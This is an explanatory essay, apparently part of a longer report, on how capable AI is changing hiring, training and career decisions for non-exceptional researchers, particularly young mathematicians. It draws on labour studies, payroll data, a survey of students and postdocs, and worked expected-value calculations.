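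Factory machines produced enough acceptable cloth that most buyers no longer needed a hand weaver, so the best weavers lost work along with the average ones. If AI can do every part of research that employers pay for, most employers may no longer need even exceptional researchers.

In Go, as in chess, people and computers played best together for only a brief period. Professional players still have an audience because people enjoy watching other people compete, but a company that wants a faster algorithm has no similar reason to care whether a person or a computer found it.

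Automation also creates occupations. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that had not existed in 1940. But Autor and Thompson note that the new work usually goes to different people, and that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. New demand for mathematicians who guide AI could therefore benefit the field without helping the mathematicians who had lost their jobs.

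### When AI lowers the entry requirement

The clerks' experience depended on which tasks computers removed altogether. AI can also make a task easier while leaving it to a person. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) extends Autor and Thompson's theory to cover this. For example, AI might let a nurse practitioner do part of a diagnosis that previously required a doctor.

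In their model, AI affects an occupation's pay in two ways. It makes each worker more productive, which can raise pay, and it lets more people qualify, which reduces it. A simple version shows how the two effects combine. Let *P* be the percentage rise in productivity, *S* the percentage rise in the number of people doing the work, and ε (the Greek letter epsilon) the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. For small changes, pay then changes by about

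((ε − 1) × *P* − *S*)/ε.

Suppose productivity rises by 10% and the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 2. If 4% more people do the work, pay rises by 3%. If 16% more people do it, pay falls by 3%. But if ε is 0.5, pay falls by 18% even with 4% more people, because the price has to drop sharply before customers buy the extra output. Ordinary theorems have few paying customers, so mathematics may be closer to this last case.

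Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated the two effects for 923 occupations by using language models to rate 19,265 tasks. The ratings covered how much expertise each task needed, whether AI could take it over completely, and how much easier AI would make it for a person. Productivity gains were generally larger in more expert occupations. The number of newly qualified people also rose with expertise, but then dropped sharply near the top.

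The drop occurs because few people are just below a very high entry requirement. Suppose expertise follows a bell curve among 100,000 people, and AI lowers the requirements for two jobs by a quarter of a standard deviation each.

| Original requirement | Qualified before | Qualified after | Newly qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation above average | 15,900 | 22,700 | 6,800 |
| 2.5 standard deviations above average | 620 | 1,220 | 600 |

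In the calibrated model, occupations in the upper middle of the pay range gain from higher productivity but lose some of the premium they earned from scarcity. The most expert occupations keep almost all of their gain from productivity, because few new workers enter them. Pay also rises in the lowest-paid occupations, because some workers leave for better jobs. Inequality between occupations increases, because easier entry offsets only part of the effect of productivity.

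The model compares occupations, not people within one, so it supports the forecast about researchers less than it seems to. Research is a highly expert occupation, so under the model, high entry requirements may protect ordinary researchers too. The model would yield Wick's prediction only if one treated ordinary and leading research posts as separate occupations with different requirements.

Even then, protection at the top isn't guaranteed. In the bell-curve example, the harder job gains only 600 candidates, but this almost doubles the number of candidates, while the easier job gains 6,800, an increase of 43%. If there are few leading posts, doubling the candidates could reduce pay a great deal. The result depends on how expertise is distributed, which Hosseini and Lichtinger had to estimate from the requirements of existing jobs.

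They also built a version that accounts for how long people need to retrain. It is easier for a nurse to become a doctor than to become a lawyer, even if medicine and law require similar expertise overall. When AI shortens retraining, pay differences between occupations eventually shrink by about 9%, mostly in the upper half of the pay range. About 80% of that reduction happens within nine years. For mathematicians, shorter retraining would bring more competition from physicists and engineers, but it would also make it easier to move into those fields.

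The estimates rely on language models' assessments of jobs, which are hard to verify, and they leave out new tasks. Some evidence from employers supports them. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries. After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay rose where the work left after automation required more expertise, but not where it required less. Employers also advertised fewer jobs in occupations that were more exposed to AI.

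## Hiring and early careers in the years of capable AI

Job advertisements are an unreliable measure of hiring because employers can post jobs they have little intention of filling. Payroll records are better because they count the people companies actually pay. US records show a clear drop in jobs for people in their early twenties whose work AI can do, but no comparable drop for older workers doing the same work. It is still unclear how much of this is due to AI, and very little of the evidence is about people with PhDs.

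### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for other employers. Their main sample follows the same companies from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could help with or take over, then measured how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

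Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% over that period, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the same calculation gave 15%. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same two exposed groups grew by about 10%.

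Companies did this mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones.

A hiring freeze can quickly reduce the share of young workers at a company, even without layoffs. According to ABC 17 News, people aged 21 to 25 made up 15.0% of staff at large public technology companies in January 2023 and 6.8% in July 2025. If these companies had dismissed nobody, hired nobody of that age and kept the same total number of staff, about half of the young group would have turned 26 in those two and a half years. Aging alone would have cut the share to about 7.5%.

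The type of AI use also mattered. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work through them together. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did worse in occupations where people handed over more, by about 10 percentage points per standard deviation. Collaborative use had no such link with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. The decline was also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most.

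Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks, than tacit knowledge, which they gain from practice and mentoring. A PhD provides a lot of both, so it is hard to say how easily AI could replace what a new researcher knows.

Other data also suggest that fewer people are getting entry-level jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger found this in an earlier study of résumés and job postings, and Tucker found it in US Census Bureau records. Employers may also be asking more of the beginners they do hire, which the consulting firm PwC calls "seniorization". PwC's US chief AI officer told *Fortune* that employers were changing what they ask for in entry-level roles (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*). This would raise the absolute bar, though not specifically in research.

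Base pay hardly changed with exposure to AI. But ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of what the best-paid researchers earn, so the study can't test the prediction of higher pay at the top.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Other things besides AI changed in these years. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The pandemic also disrupted beginners' education, and remote work may have made them less attractive to employers.

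To test some of these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth in the most and least exposed groups of occupations, then adjusted for other differences between them. The table shows the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 at companies with records back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
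| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, but the measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office jobs. Over-hiring by technology companies can't be the whole explanation either, because excluding computer occupations barely changes the gap and excluding technology companies shrinks it only slightly.

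Education is a more serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap and makes the estimate too imprecise to rule out zero. AI may be best at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Alternatively, something else may have hurt graduates. Cline and Kaymak at the Cleveland Fed found that young graduates' chances of finding a job had been declining for decades, since before the pandemic and AI (summarised in All4Ed, 2026).

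Nearly all researchers have degrees, so the findings for graduate occupations are relevant to them. In occupations where more than 70% of workers are graduates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment declined overall, with much smaller differences between jobs more and less exposed to AI. If AI were the main cause of the decline, one would expect the more exposed graduate jobs to do clearly worse.

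The timing gives somewhat more support to AI as the cause. By mid-2020, employment among young people in exposed occupations was about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level, relative to young people in the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain by late 2022. The other 17 came later and continued after interest rates had stopped rising, so that part of the fall is hard to explain as a correction of pandemic hiring.

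Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed this method as closely as they could with ADP's data and still found a link with AI. They also compared jobs within the same company to remove the effects of company-wide factors. The results pointed in the same direction, but their precision depended on which companies they included.

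The size of the effect outside ADP's customers is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers averaged 13.2 percentage points in ADP's data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. Companies that employ industrial researchers are probably in these sectors, so the ADP findings are more relevant to industrial research than the national average suggests.

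### The missing white-collar jobs

In *1m+ missing jobs*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, Irwin and Brown (2026) measured the change more simply. They found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with 33.4 million if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the shortfall of 1.5 million to people never being hired, not to layoffs, which fits the payroll study.

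But the calculation doesn't identify a cause, and it assumes that growth would have continued at the same rate. If underlying growth after 2019 had been about two-thirds of a percentage point a year lower, there would be no missing jobs by 2026. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as other possible causes.

Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, argues that the right comparison is with a world without generative AI. The title of his own essay on white-collar industries, *Three Million Missing Jobs*, gives twice the report's figure. Estimates this far apart are hard to use as a measure of AI's effect, regardless of which jobs and trends they start from. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that core white-collar sectors began losing jobs long before AI threatened widespread losses.

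The report's figures on job advertisements come closer to isolating AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the whole economy. This fall is modest, since a share of 20%, for example, would drop to between 18.4% and 19.4%. Hiring may have fallen much more in particular places and industries. Center for Urban Future's *Strengthening NYC's Entry-Level Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a steep drop in entry-level technology hiring in New York City.

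### What is known about people with PhDs

People usually finish a PhD in their late twenties or later, so they are older than the group with the largest losses. In the payroll study, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 4.8 percentage points for ages 26 to 30 and 1.4 points for ages 31 to 34. Both gaps could be due to chance. A second sample, of companies with records since 2021, showed a gap of 7.4 points for ages 26 to 30, which is less likely to be due to chance.

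Neither figure shows what happened to new PhDs. The payroll data group people by age, so a 29-year-old who has just finished a PhD, and may be applying for a first full-time job, is in the same group as people with seven years' experience. If employers are avoiding beginners, new PhDs could be doing much worse than the average for their age.

The study also compares people by age, whereas the forecast is about ability. It places a brilliant 23-year-old in a group whose employment fell and a mid-ranked researcher aged 45 in one whose employment grew. The evidence so far is more consistent with a forecast that beginners will have trouble getting started than with one that unexceptional people will lose their jobs.

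Universities may not follow the same pattern. In the American Community Survey, young people's employment in education, health and public administration grew 24.5 percentage points more in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. ADP's data showed a gap of 7.4 points in the other direction. Part of the difference comes from changes in how the government weights its survey, since the survey's gap shrinks by 13 points without the weights. The category also includes hospitals and government offices, so it is a poor measure of academic hiring. Still, these results are a good reason not to apply the 19% figure to universities.

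#### Academic hiring takes a year to show up

There is less data on PhDs, and it is older. The drop in new mathematics PhDs going to industry in 2024 came before AI could do research, and the Computing Research Association's mixed findings on computing departments date from 2025, so neither shows how universities reacted to AI's results in the summer and autumn of 2026.

American mathematics departments typically advertise posts in the autumn and make offers in the winter and spring for jobs that start the following autumn. Most people who started in autumn 2026 therefore got their offers before AI's August results, and well before OpenAI's October release. The first full hiring season since then is still under way, so there are no data yet on how many people departments will hire, how good they will be or what they will earn.

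Counts of advertised posts will give the first indication, followed by applications to PhD programmes. But a department may advertise a post and later cancel it, and applications could rise because young graduates can't find jobs elsewhere.

#### Funding cuts or AI?

Cuts in research funding could reduce the number of posts much as AI could. The best way to distinguish the two causes is to compare fields and countries. A general funding cut should also reduce posts in chemistry and biology, including for researchers whose laboratory work AI can't do, and mostly in the country that made the cut. AI should reduce posts more in pure mathematics and theoretical computer science than in laboratory sciences, including in countries where funding has been steady.

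Comparing different kinds of post can also help separate the effect of AI from that of funding. Grants pay for many postdocs, while teaching income supports many permanent posts. If postdocs disappeared across the sciences but teaching posts didn't, funding would be the more likely explanation. If both declined mainly in mathematics, AI would be a more plausible cause, though a fall in student numbers could also cause this.

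These tests can't separate the two causes completely, because AI can be a reason for cutting a budget. In a survey of young mathematicians, one respondent worried about AI "as a justification for hiring less tenure-track faculty" and spending less on mathematical research. A government that accepted this argument would be cutting funding because of AI, or at least because of its beliefs about AI.

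### What young mathematicians expect

Brandenberger and two other MIT mathematicians conducted that survey between September 17 and October 8, 2026. They first sent an online form to colleagues at other universities, who forwarded it to their departments. It also spread by word of mouth and through conference group chats. Of the 268 respondents, about 85% were graduate students and 15% were postdocs. They came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and most worked in pure mathematics.

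Of the 266 people who answered the survey's question about staying in academic mathematics, 186 (69.9%) had become less likely to stay over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives other figures from the survey's charts. Of the 262 who answered a question about tenure-track jobs, 76% expected AI to make it harder for them to get one and 7% expected it to make it easier. In response to another question, 77% said they felt less motivated to work on research and 10% said they felt more motivated.

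These are large majorities, but the sample was informal and self-selected. The response rate is unknown, and people more worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Brandenberger and colleagues caution against treating the survey as rigorous data collection. It is more reliable as evidence that many young mathematicians are worried than as an estimate of the exact share, such as 70%.

The survey also measures expectations, not job outcomes. It counts a drop in someone's chance of staying from 95% to 90% the same as a drop from 95% to 10%. Respondents had no special knowledge of future budgets, and several called the job market impossible to predict. One thought the job search would become harder only if the number of tenure-track jobs fell drastically, but more competition could also make it harder.

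Almost all the responses came before OpenAI's October 6 release. The mood may have become worse since then, or people may have adjusted.

If many young mathematicians leave, the effect on the bar will depend on who they are. The most able may have the best offers elsewhere, and if they leave, weaker candidates could get academic posts. But people may instead leave because they can't afford years of uncertainty, or because they dislike working with AI. The survey did not measure ability. One respondent, who mentioned their own "relative mediocrity as a mathematician", did not see AI being better at research as a reason to quit. They wanted to understand mathematics, and had never expected a job that consisted only of that.

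Unequal access to AI was already a concern. Of the 181 people who answered a question about paying for AI subscriptions, 62% paid for at least one themselves, 23% had access through their university or department, and 20% had access through an adviser or research group (respondents could choose more than one answer). One respondent feared that unless hiring criteria changed, the job market would become a struggle between those who could afford the most powerful models and those who couldn't.

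A more representative survey may follow. Mark Hagen, a mathematician at the University of Bristol, understands that others are planning a rigorous one with social scientists. He has been collecting detailed public responses that include people's positions and circumstances, but he says in *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) that this isn't a rigorous survey.

### Learning on problems that AI can solve

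Beginners face worse job prospects and may also lose the work they learn from. They have usually learned by doing useful work that was easy enough for someone inexperienced. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, makes this point about ordinary employment in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (2026), where he calls AI a cut in the subsidy that supported those apprenticeships.

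Suppose a company pays a new researcher $150,000 in the first year, and the researcher does routine work worth $110,000. That work subsidizes the researcher's training, which costs the company the remaining $40,000. If AI can do the same work for $10,000, the researcher saves the company only $10,000 by doing it. Training then costs $140,000, even though the researcher is just as able and learns just as fast.

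A company that pays to train a researcher might get the money back if the researcher later produces work worth much more than their salary, but the researcher can leave for a rival once trained. Each company can save money by hiring people others have trained, and if they all do this, few people will get the experience companies want.

Universities are different because training researchers is one of their purposes, but PhD supervisors have also relied on small projects that were useful to someone. One survey respondent's first paper began when an older graduate student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations that extended an earlier paper. The calculations would not have been hard for AI, but doing them gave the respondent a research project and a mentor who helped throughout the PhD. The respondent urged mathematicians to keep giving such problems to students even when ChatGPT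 can solve them.

That would preserve the training, but if a calculation takes AI an hour and a student three months, the supervisor has to either wait three months or ask AI first and give the student a problem whose answer is already known. Students can still learn from such problems, as they do from many exercises. But they would no longer have a publishable result at the end, which still matters when they apply for jobs.

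#### The risk of starting a long project

Students can also lose a project after they have started it. Some respondents said AI had already beaten them or people they knew to a result. One had lost interest in at least two projects because AI might solve the problem after they had spent two months on it. Another wrote that it was no longer possible to publish partial results, since someone might quickly publish a full solution.

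The danger is much greater for long projects. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that someone using AI will solve a student's problem. The student would have an 86% chance of finishing a three-month project first, but only a 16% chance with a three-year project. A sensible student would choose short projects. Yet long projects are where students learn to recover from failed approaches and decide whether an idea is worth another year, and according to the forecast, this kind of judgement will become more valuable.

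Students can reduce the risk by working on questions that nobody else knows about. Some respondents had become afraid to discuss unfinished work or list open problems in their papers. Keeping quiet protects a project, but it also means talking less with people who could help. That makes it a worse strategy for students without a strong supervisor than for those who can get good advice in private.

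AI can help beginners too. Some respondents said they got stuck less often, or understood papers faster because they didn't have to wait for an adviser to answer a question. But one of them said that when AI suggested five ideas, it was hard to keep looking for a sixth, and that they had missed some obvious observations as a result.

#### The price of a postdoc

Postdocs face a more direct comparison with AI because grants often pay for them to produce research. One respondent described a hypothetical administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and a $40,000-a-year postdoc grant. AI's October results suggest the comparison isn't far-fetched. At Leech and colleagues' rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 per result, $40,000 would pay for 40 to 400 attempts. If one in 11 succeeded, as in OpenAI's trial, roughly 4 to 36 problems would be solved at least in part.

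Few postdocs could match even the lower figure in a year. But a postdoc also teaches, supervises students, talks to colleagues and gradually learns to run a research group. Using AI instead does not train future professors. A university that considers only the cost of theorems will therefore undervalue postdocs, and it may not notice for years, because the people it failed to train would not have applied for permanent posts until later.

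The saving is also smaller if somebody has to read and check the results. A professor who replaces a postdoc with AI may get more proofs but lose the person who had time to check them. Some early-career mathematicians already do this work. One respondent said that several professors had given them AI proofs to check, and that this was insulting because it reduced them from a collaborator to a checker. Checking could still be good training if the student then explained or extended the argument, but not if the student did nothing else.

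#### Could mathematics need more people?

Another respondent found it equally plausible that AI would increase demand for mathematicians, because more of them would be needed to keep up with it. One student's experience is some evidence of that need. The student's project stalled for several weeks because a closely related AI-generated paper was so unclear that the student couldn't make out its main theorem. The paper's human authors couldn't explain it well either.

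If it takes one mathematician three months to understand an AI paper and write a clear account of it, the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release would take about 180 years of work. That is about 2% of a year's working time for the roughly 8,000 research mathematicians in American universities. If AI companies released as many papers every month, the work would take 27% of these mathematicians' time. Very deep results could take far longer than three months each.

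Explaining AI's proofs could suit mid-ranked researchers and give beginners something useful to do. But AI may become better at explaining its own proofs, and mathematicians may decide that most of the papers aren't worth understanding. Even if the work is needed, it may not be funded. One respondent found it hard to imagine anyone funding it on a large scale, and thought that most of the people promoting it were tenured mathematicians.

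## The choices open to a researcher who is not exceptional

Students who want to start a PhD in autumn 2027 have to apply this winter, before anyone knows how universities will respond to AI's results. They need to estimate both their chance of getting a research post and how well they would do without one.

### Before a PhD

A simple calculation shows that both estimates matter. It values each outcome in arbitrary units that cover pay, security and interest: 100 for a research post, 60 for leaving research after the PhD, and 70 for starting another career now. If *p* is the chance of getting a post, the PhD is worth 100*p* + 60(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 70 when *p* is above 25%.

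If AI makes other employers less keen to hire people with PhDs, leaving later might be worth only 50. The student then needs a chance above 40%, even if there are as many research posts as before. Someone with a 30% chance should start the PhD in the first case but not in the second.

| Situation | Research post | Leaving after the PhD | Other career now | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 60 | 70 | 25% |
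| Leaving later is worth less | 100 | 50 | 70 | 40% |
| Research becomes less enjoyable | 80 | 60 | 70 | 50% |
| AI also harms the other career | 100 | 50 | 60 | 20% |
| Low pay during the PhD costs 5 | 95 | 55 | 70 | 38% |

Research has already become less enjoyable for some people. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous PhD student explains their decision to leave academia after graduating. They love spending months stuck on a problem and don't want a career organising results that machines have produced. They aren't leaving because of job security or AI's greater ability. Others enjoy the PhD itself. If that enjoyment is worth 5 units more than the lost pay, the chance needed in the original example falls to 12.5%.

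Another career may not be safe either. Steele and Cruz averaged five projections of how exposed occupations are to AI. Finance, computing, engineering, law and education all had above-median pay and above-median exposure, while healthcare had the most jobs with high pay and lower exposure. Lozano-Robledo (2026), in *What should we tell our students?*, writes that some students who had planned to go to graduate school in mathematics are now considering fields as distant as law. By Steele and Cruz's measure, those who choose law would be moving from one exposed field to another. But the projections disagree widely (one put morticians among the most exposed workers), and exposure doesn't necessarily mean job losses.

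The calculation also assumes that a student who starts a PhD will finish it. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, an online post for junior AI safety researchers who might start in autumn 2025, points out that applying takes little effort and that students can leave if something better comes up. The option to leave can make starting a PhD the better choice. Take a student with a 30% chance of a post, for whom leaving after the PhD is worth 50. Finishing is worth 65 on average, so the other career, worth 70, is better. But suppose that after a year the student will learn whether the chance is really 60% or zero, each equally likely. If it is 60%, continuing is worth 80. If it is zero, the student switches to the other career a year late, for 68. Starting the PhD is now worth 74 on average, more than the other career. A student who plans to start and then reconsider should decide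 in advance what news would make them leave.

### Near the end of a PhD and in mid-career

Someone who wouldn't start a PhD today may still be right to finish one. If leaving without the degree is worth 50, leaving with it is worth 60, and the last year of work subtracts 5, finishing is still better, at 55 against 50, even with no chance of a research post.

The harder decision is whether to take a postdoc. Suppose a permanent research post is worth 100, leaving now is worth 60, and leaving after a two-year postdoc is worth 55. The postdoc is the better choice if the chance of it leading to a permanent post is above 11%. If jobs outside research are disappearing so quickly that leaving in two years will be worth only 40, the chance has to be above 33%. A new graduate therefore needs to know how quickly outside offers are getting worse, and applying for a few of those jobs alongside postdocs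 is an easy way to find out.

Researchers in mid-career have more to lose by waiting, because retraining gets harder with age. If keeping the post is worth 100, leaving now is worth 60, and losing the post later is worth 30, they should stay if they have at least a 43% chance of keeping it. Tenured professors usually have much better odds than that. Industrial researchers may not, since a company can close a research group within a year. Most tenured researchers are therefore deciding what to work on rather than whether to leave. Some do leave. In *Letter to a PhD student*, David Bessis describes giving up a permanent research post at 35 because he questioned what value he was bringing to the world.

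### Who would pay for the remaining work

People often suggest that choosing which problems to work on will remain a job for humans. Universities and companies pay for this, but usually as part of a senior job, so there are few openings for new PhDs. In *PhD Resources*, a guide for prospective PhD students in AI, Tran writes that "the bar is moving upward" and advises students to ask what would remain to be done after they and a team of strong AI agents had explored the obvious ideas.

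AI may learn to do this work too. In *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, Ranade (2026) expects that people will create benchmarks for asking good questions and giving clear explanations, and that AI will then become good at both, as it did at proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), however, a group of geometers insists that mathematicians must remain the only judges of whether a result is interesting. This rule could reserve the task for people, but it wouldn't provide money to employ them.

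#### Explaining and checking AI's results

*We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for new jobs. Sahai imagines AI designing a one-terawatt fusion power plant that uses principles no human has thought of. AI might prove that the plant is safe, but the proof would apply only to a mathematical model, and people would still need to judge whether the model matched the real plant. Sahai wants many research groups to spend a term or a year at a time understanding ideas like those behind the plant, with AI's help.

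Patience would matter more than speed in such work. Sahai considers the objection that AI could help a few people do all of this work, and replies that deep understanding takes each person time. Etingof and Gerovitch compare mathematical expertise to a fire department, which society has to maintain even when nothing is burning.

The Simons Foundation (2026) has announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. Even if it spent all of that on salaries of $100,000 a year, it could pay for only 150 person-years of work, and explaining OpenAI's October papers would take about 180. One foundation can help people through a transition, but governments or companies would have to fund a new profession of explainers.

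#### Formal verification

Writing proofs in Lean was a rare skill until recently, but AI has made it much less rare. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists Fermat's Last Theorem among results that already have formal proofs.

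Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (seewoo5, 2026) describes people who thought they had verified a solution to a famous problem, when Lean had checked a different statement. Catching such errors takes mathematical training, though probably much less time than writing the proof used to.

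Software companies are the most plausible employers. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, is a vice president at Amazon's cloud business and chief architect of the organisation that develops Lean. In the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), he discusses how to trust AI-written code. A company that runs such code has a commercial reason to pay someone to specify exactly what the code should do. It is unclear how many jobs this will create, and AI can help write specifications too.

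#### Teaching

Teaching already supports many academic jobs. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker expects good teaching and exposition to count for more, and research ability alone to no longer be enough. This would help competent researchers who teach well, but it would raise the bar for good researchers who teach less well.

AI already does part of the work of teaching. Steele and Cruz found that people often use Claude for lesson plans and explanations, but tend to work through these tasks with it instead of handing them over. This is consistent with a future in which professors keep their jobs and prepare classes faster. But a university could also give each professor more students, and then it would need fewer professors.

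#### Applied work and AI safety

Mid-ranked researchers can be useful in applied work without competing with the world's best mathematicians. A hospital with one statistician needs someone who understands its patients and data, and that person's rank among mathematicians hardly matters. Bhalgat notes in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* that training one large model can cost more than most academic laboratories spend on research in a year. Academic AI research has therefore shifted towards work that needs less computing power, such as theory, benchmark design, and projects with lawyers or doctors.

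The hospital could also ask AI instead of hiring a statistician, because it needs answers to questions about its data and patients but not necessarily a person to find them. A researcher's job is safer if it includes gathering data, talking to doctors and taking responsibility for mistakes. This work takes time to learn, so a pure mathematician who starts only after failing to find an academic job may be competing against people who can already do it.

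Etingof and Gerovitch also recommend AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. AI companies, governments and charities fund it, and some of the research doesn't require training a large model. There is no reliable count of jobs for mathematicians in the field. AI companies are automating their own research, so a safety researcher at one of them may face the same competition from AI as other researchers.

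#### Evaluating AI

Some companies pay mathematicians to test AI. jobRxiv's *Mathematics Domain Expert* advertises a part-time job with Mercor. The work includes reviewing AI's reasoning, writing reference proofs and designing benchmarks. Mercor wants senior, practising mathematicians, so a new PhD without a research post might not qualify. One advertisement is little evidence of the market's size.

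The job also gets harder as AI improves. At a 2025 symposium that seewoo5 attended, about 35 mathematicians, mostly professors and postdocs, tried to write 50 research-level problems that AI couldn't solve. ChatGPT solved many of their first problems within 15 minutes, so they had to write harder ones. By spring 2026, a newer model could solve 38% of the final set. Anyone who earns a living this way has to keep finding questions that AI gets wrong, so the absolute bar rises with every new model. Their work can raise it further by helping to train the next one.

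### Advice from people with different jobs

Most published advice comes from people who already have secure jobs. Etingof, a professor at MIT, and Gerovitch, a senior lecturer there, advise young mathematicians to build skills that would be useful in many possible futures, to learn broadly while mastering some subjects, and to follow their hearts.

Broad skills improve a student's options outside academia, so a PhD can be worthwhile even with a lower chance of an academic post. But hiring committees have traditionally rewarded specialists with several papers in one area, so a student who builds broad skills before committees change may have a better fallback and a weaker application.

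In *Follow Your Heart?*, Khovanova thinks the last part is bad advice. Many of her friends' children once wanted to be opera singers, and all of them ended up doing something else. She considers mathematics more practical because it can lead to work in finance, programming, teaching and other fields. But several of those fields are now highly exposed to AI, so this advantage over opera is less reassuring now.

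Baker, who sits on several journals' editorial boards, thinks AI will soon be at least as creative as the best mathematicians. He wants the profession to return to its more human side, including teaching, mentoring and explaining. He describes AI as a fantastic tool for someone at his career stage, but acknowledges that students and researchers without tenure have good reason to be frightened.

seewoo5 wrote in March 2026, two months before finishing a PhD at Berkeley, with a postdoc ahead but no idea whether another job would follow. The advice was "do not worry too much", with a warning that it might soon be out of date. If AI solves a student's problem, the student should learn from the solution and move on to harder problems until AI fails, then solve one of those.

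This strategy was reasonable in March, when seewoo5 had not yet seen AI solve a major, widely known open problem. By December, AI had solved several. The strategy works only if some problems are too hard for AI but not for the student. An exceptional researcher might still find a few, perhaps by using AI well, but a mid-ranked one may find none and would do better to look for work that people need done even when AI can solve the underlying problem.

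Tenured researchers can give good advice, but they won't suffer if it is wrong. Lozano-Robledo, who has tenure, acknowledges this privilege before telling students to "keep calm and carry on studying math". In 2026, Proofs and Prompts also published his reply to the anonymous student, *A Response to "Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?"*, which urges critics to stay and change the field from within. That would benefit mathematics, but a student with a 10% chance of a post would bear most of the risk. In *Letter to a worried student*, Madore (2026) is more cautious and tells a student who was considering another career that he can't promise anything.

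In *Letter to young mathematicians*, by contrast, Slijepcevic (2026) argues that mathematicians have never been more needed. Slijepcevic is a professor in Zagreb and heads a company, so the argument draws on some practical experience, but the writer's own position is also unusually safe.

### Judging one's own rank

The calculation depends on the researcher's chance of success. People often estimate theirs badly, partly because they compare themselves with those around them. If a department admits only the top 10% of students in a field, its median student is at the 95th percentile overall but may feel average or worse. Bessis warns that impostor syndrome, the feeling of being less able than others believe, can distort decisions about whether to leave.

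Students also mistake speed for ability. Sahai remembers fellow undergraduates who could understand new mathematics but took much longer than the fastest students. Almost all of them gave up on research. Tao wrote in 2024 that nobody needs to be a genius to make useful contributions, and that hard work, learning one's field and talking to other mathematicians matter more. This is still good advice about doing mathematics, but it doesn't settle whether a university will pay for those contributions when AI can make similar ones.

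AI makes it harder for students to judge their own ability. They cannot infer their rank from losing to AI, since AI also beats the people they will compete with for jobs. And a strong paper written with AI may reflect the model's ability more than theirs. A student can get better evidence by working on a problem without AI for a few weeks, then explaining the attempt to someone who will ask difficult questions. An opinion from a mathematician outside the department also helps, because supervisors may have their own reasons to keep a student or send one away.

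Past students' careers are also informative, particularly if the department includes those who left research, but the numbers are usually small. If three of a supervisor's last ten students got research posts, the underlying chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which includes both the 25% and the 40% thresholds in the first example. With 30 out of 100 similar students, the range narrows to 21% to 40%. The true uncertainty is wider because these students looked for jobs in an earlier market.

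A job offer is better evidence than any of this, because an employer loses money by hiring the wrong person. Students can therefore test their fallback by doing internships and applying for jobs outside academia while they still have time to change course.

### What departments and funders could change

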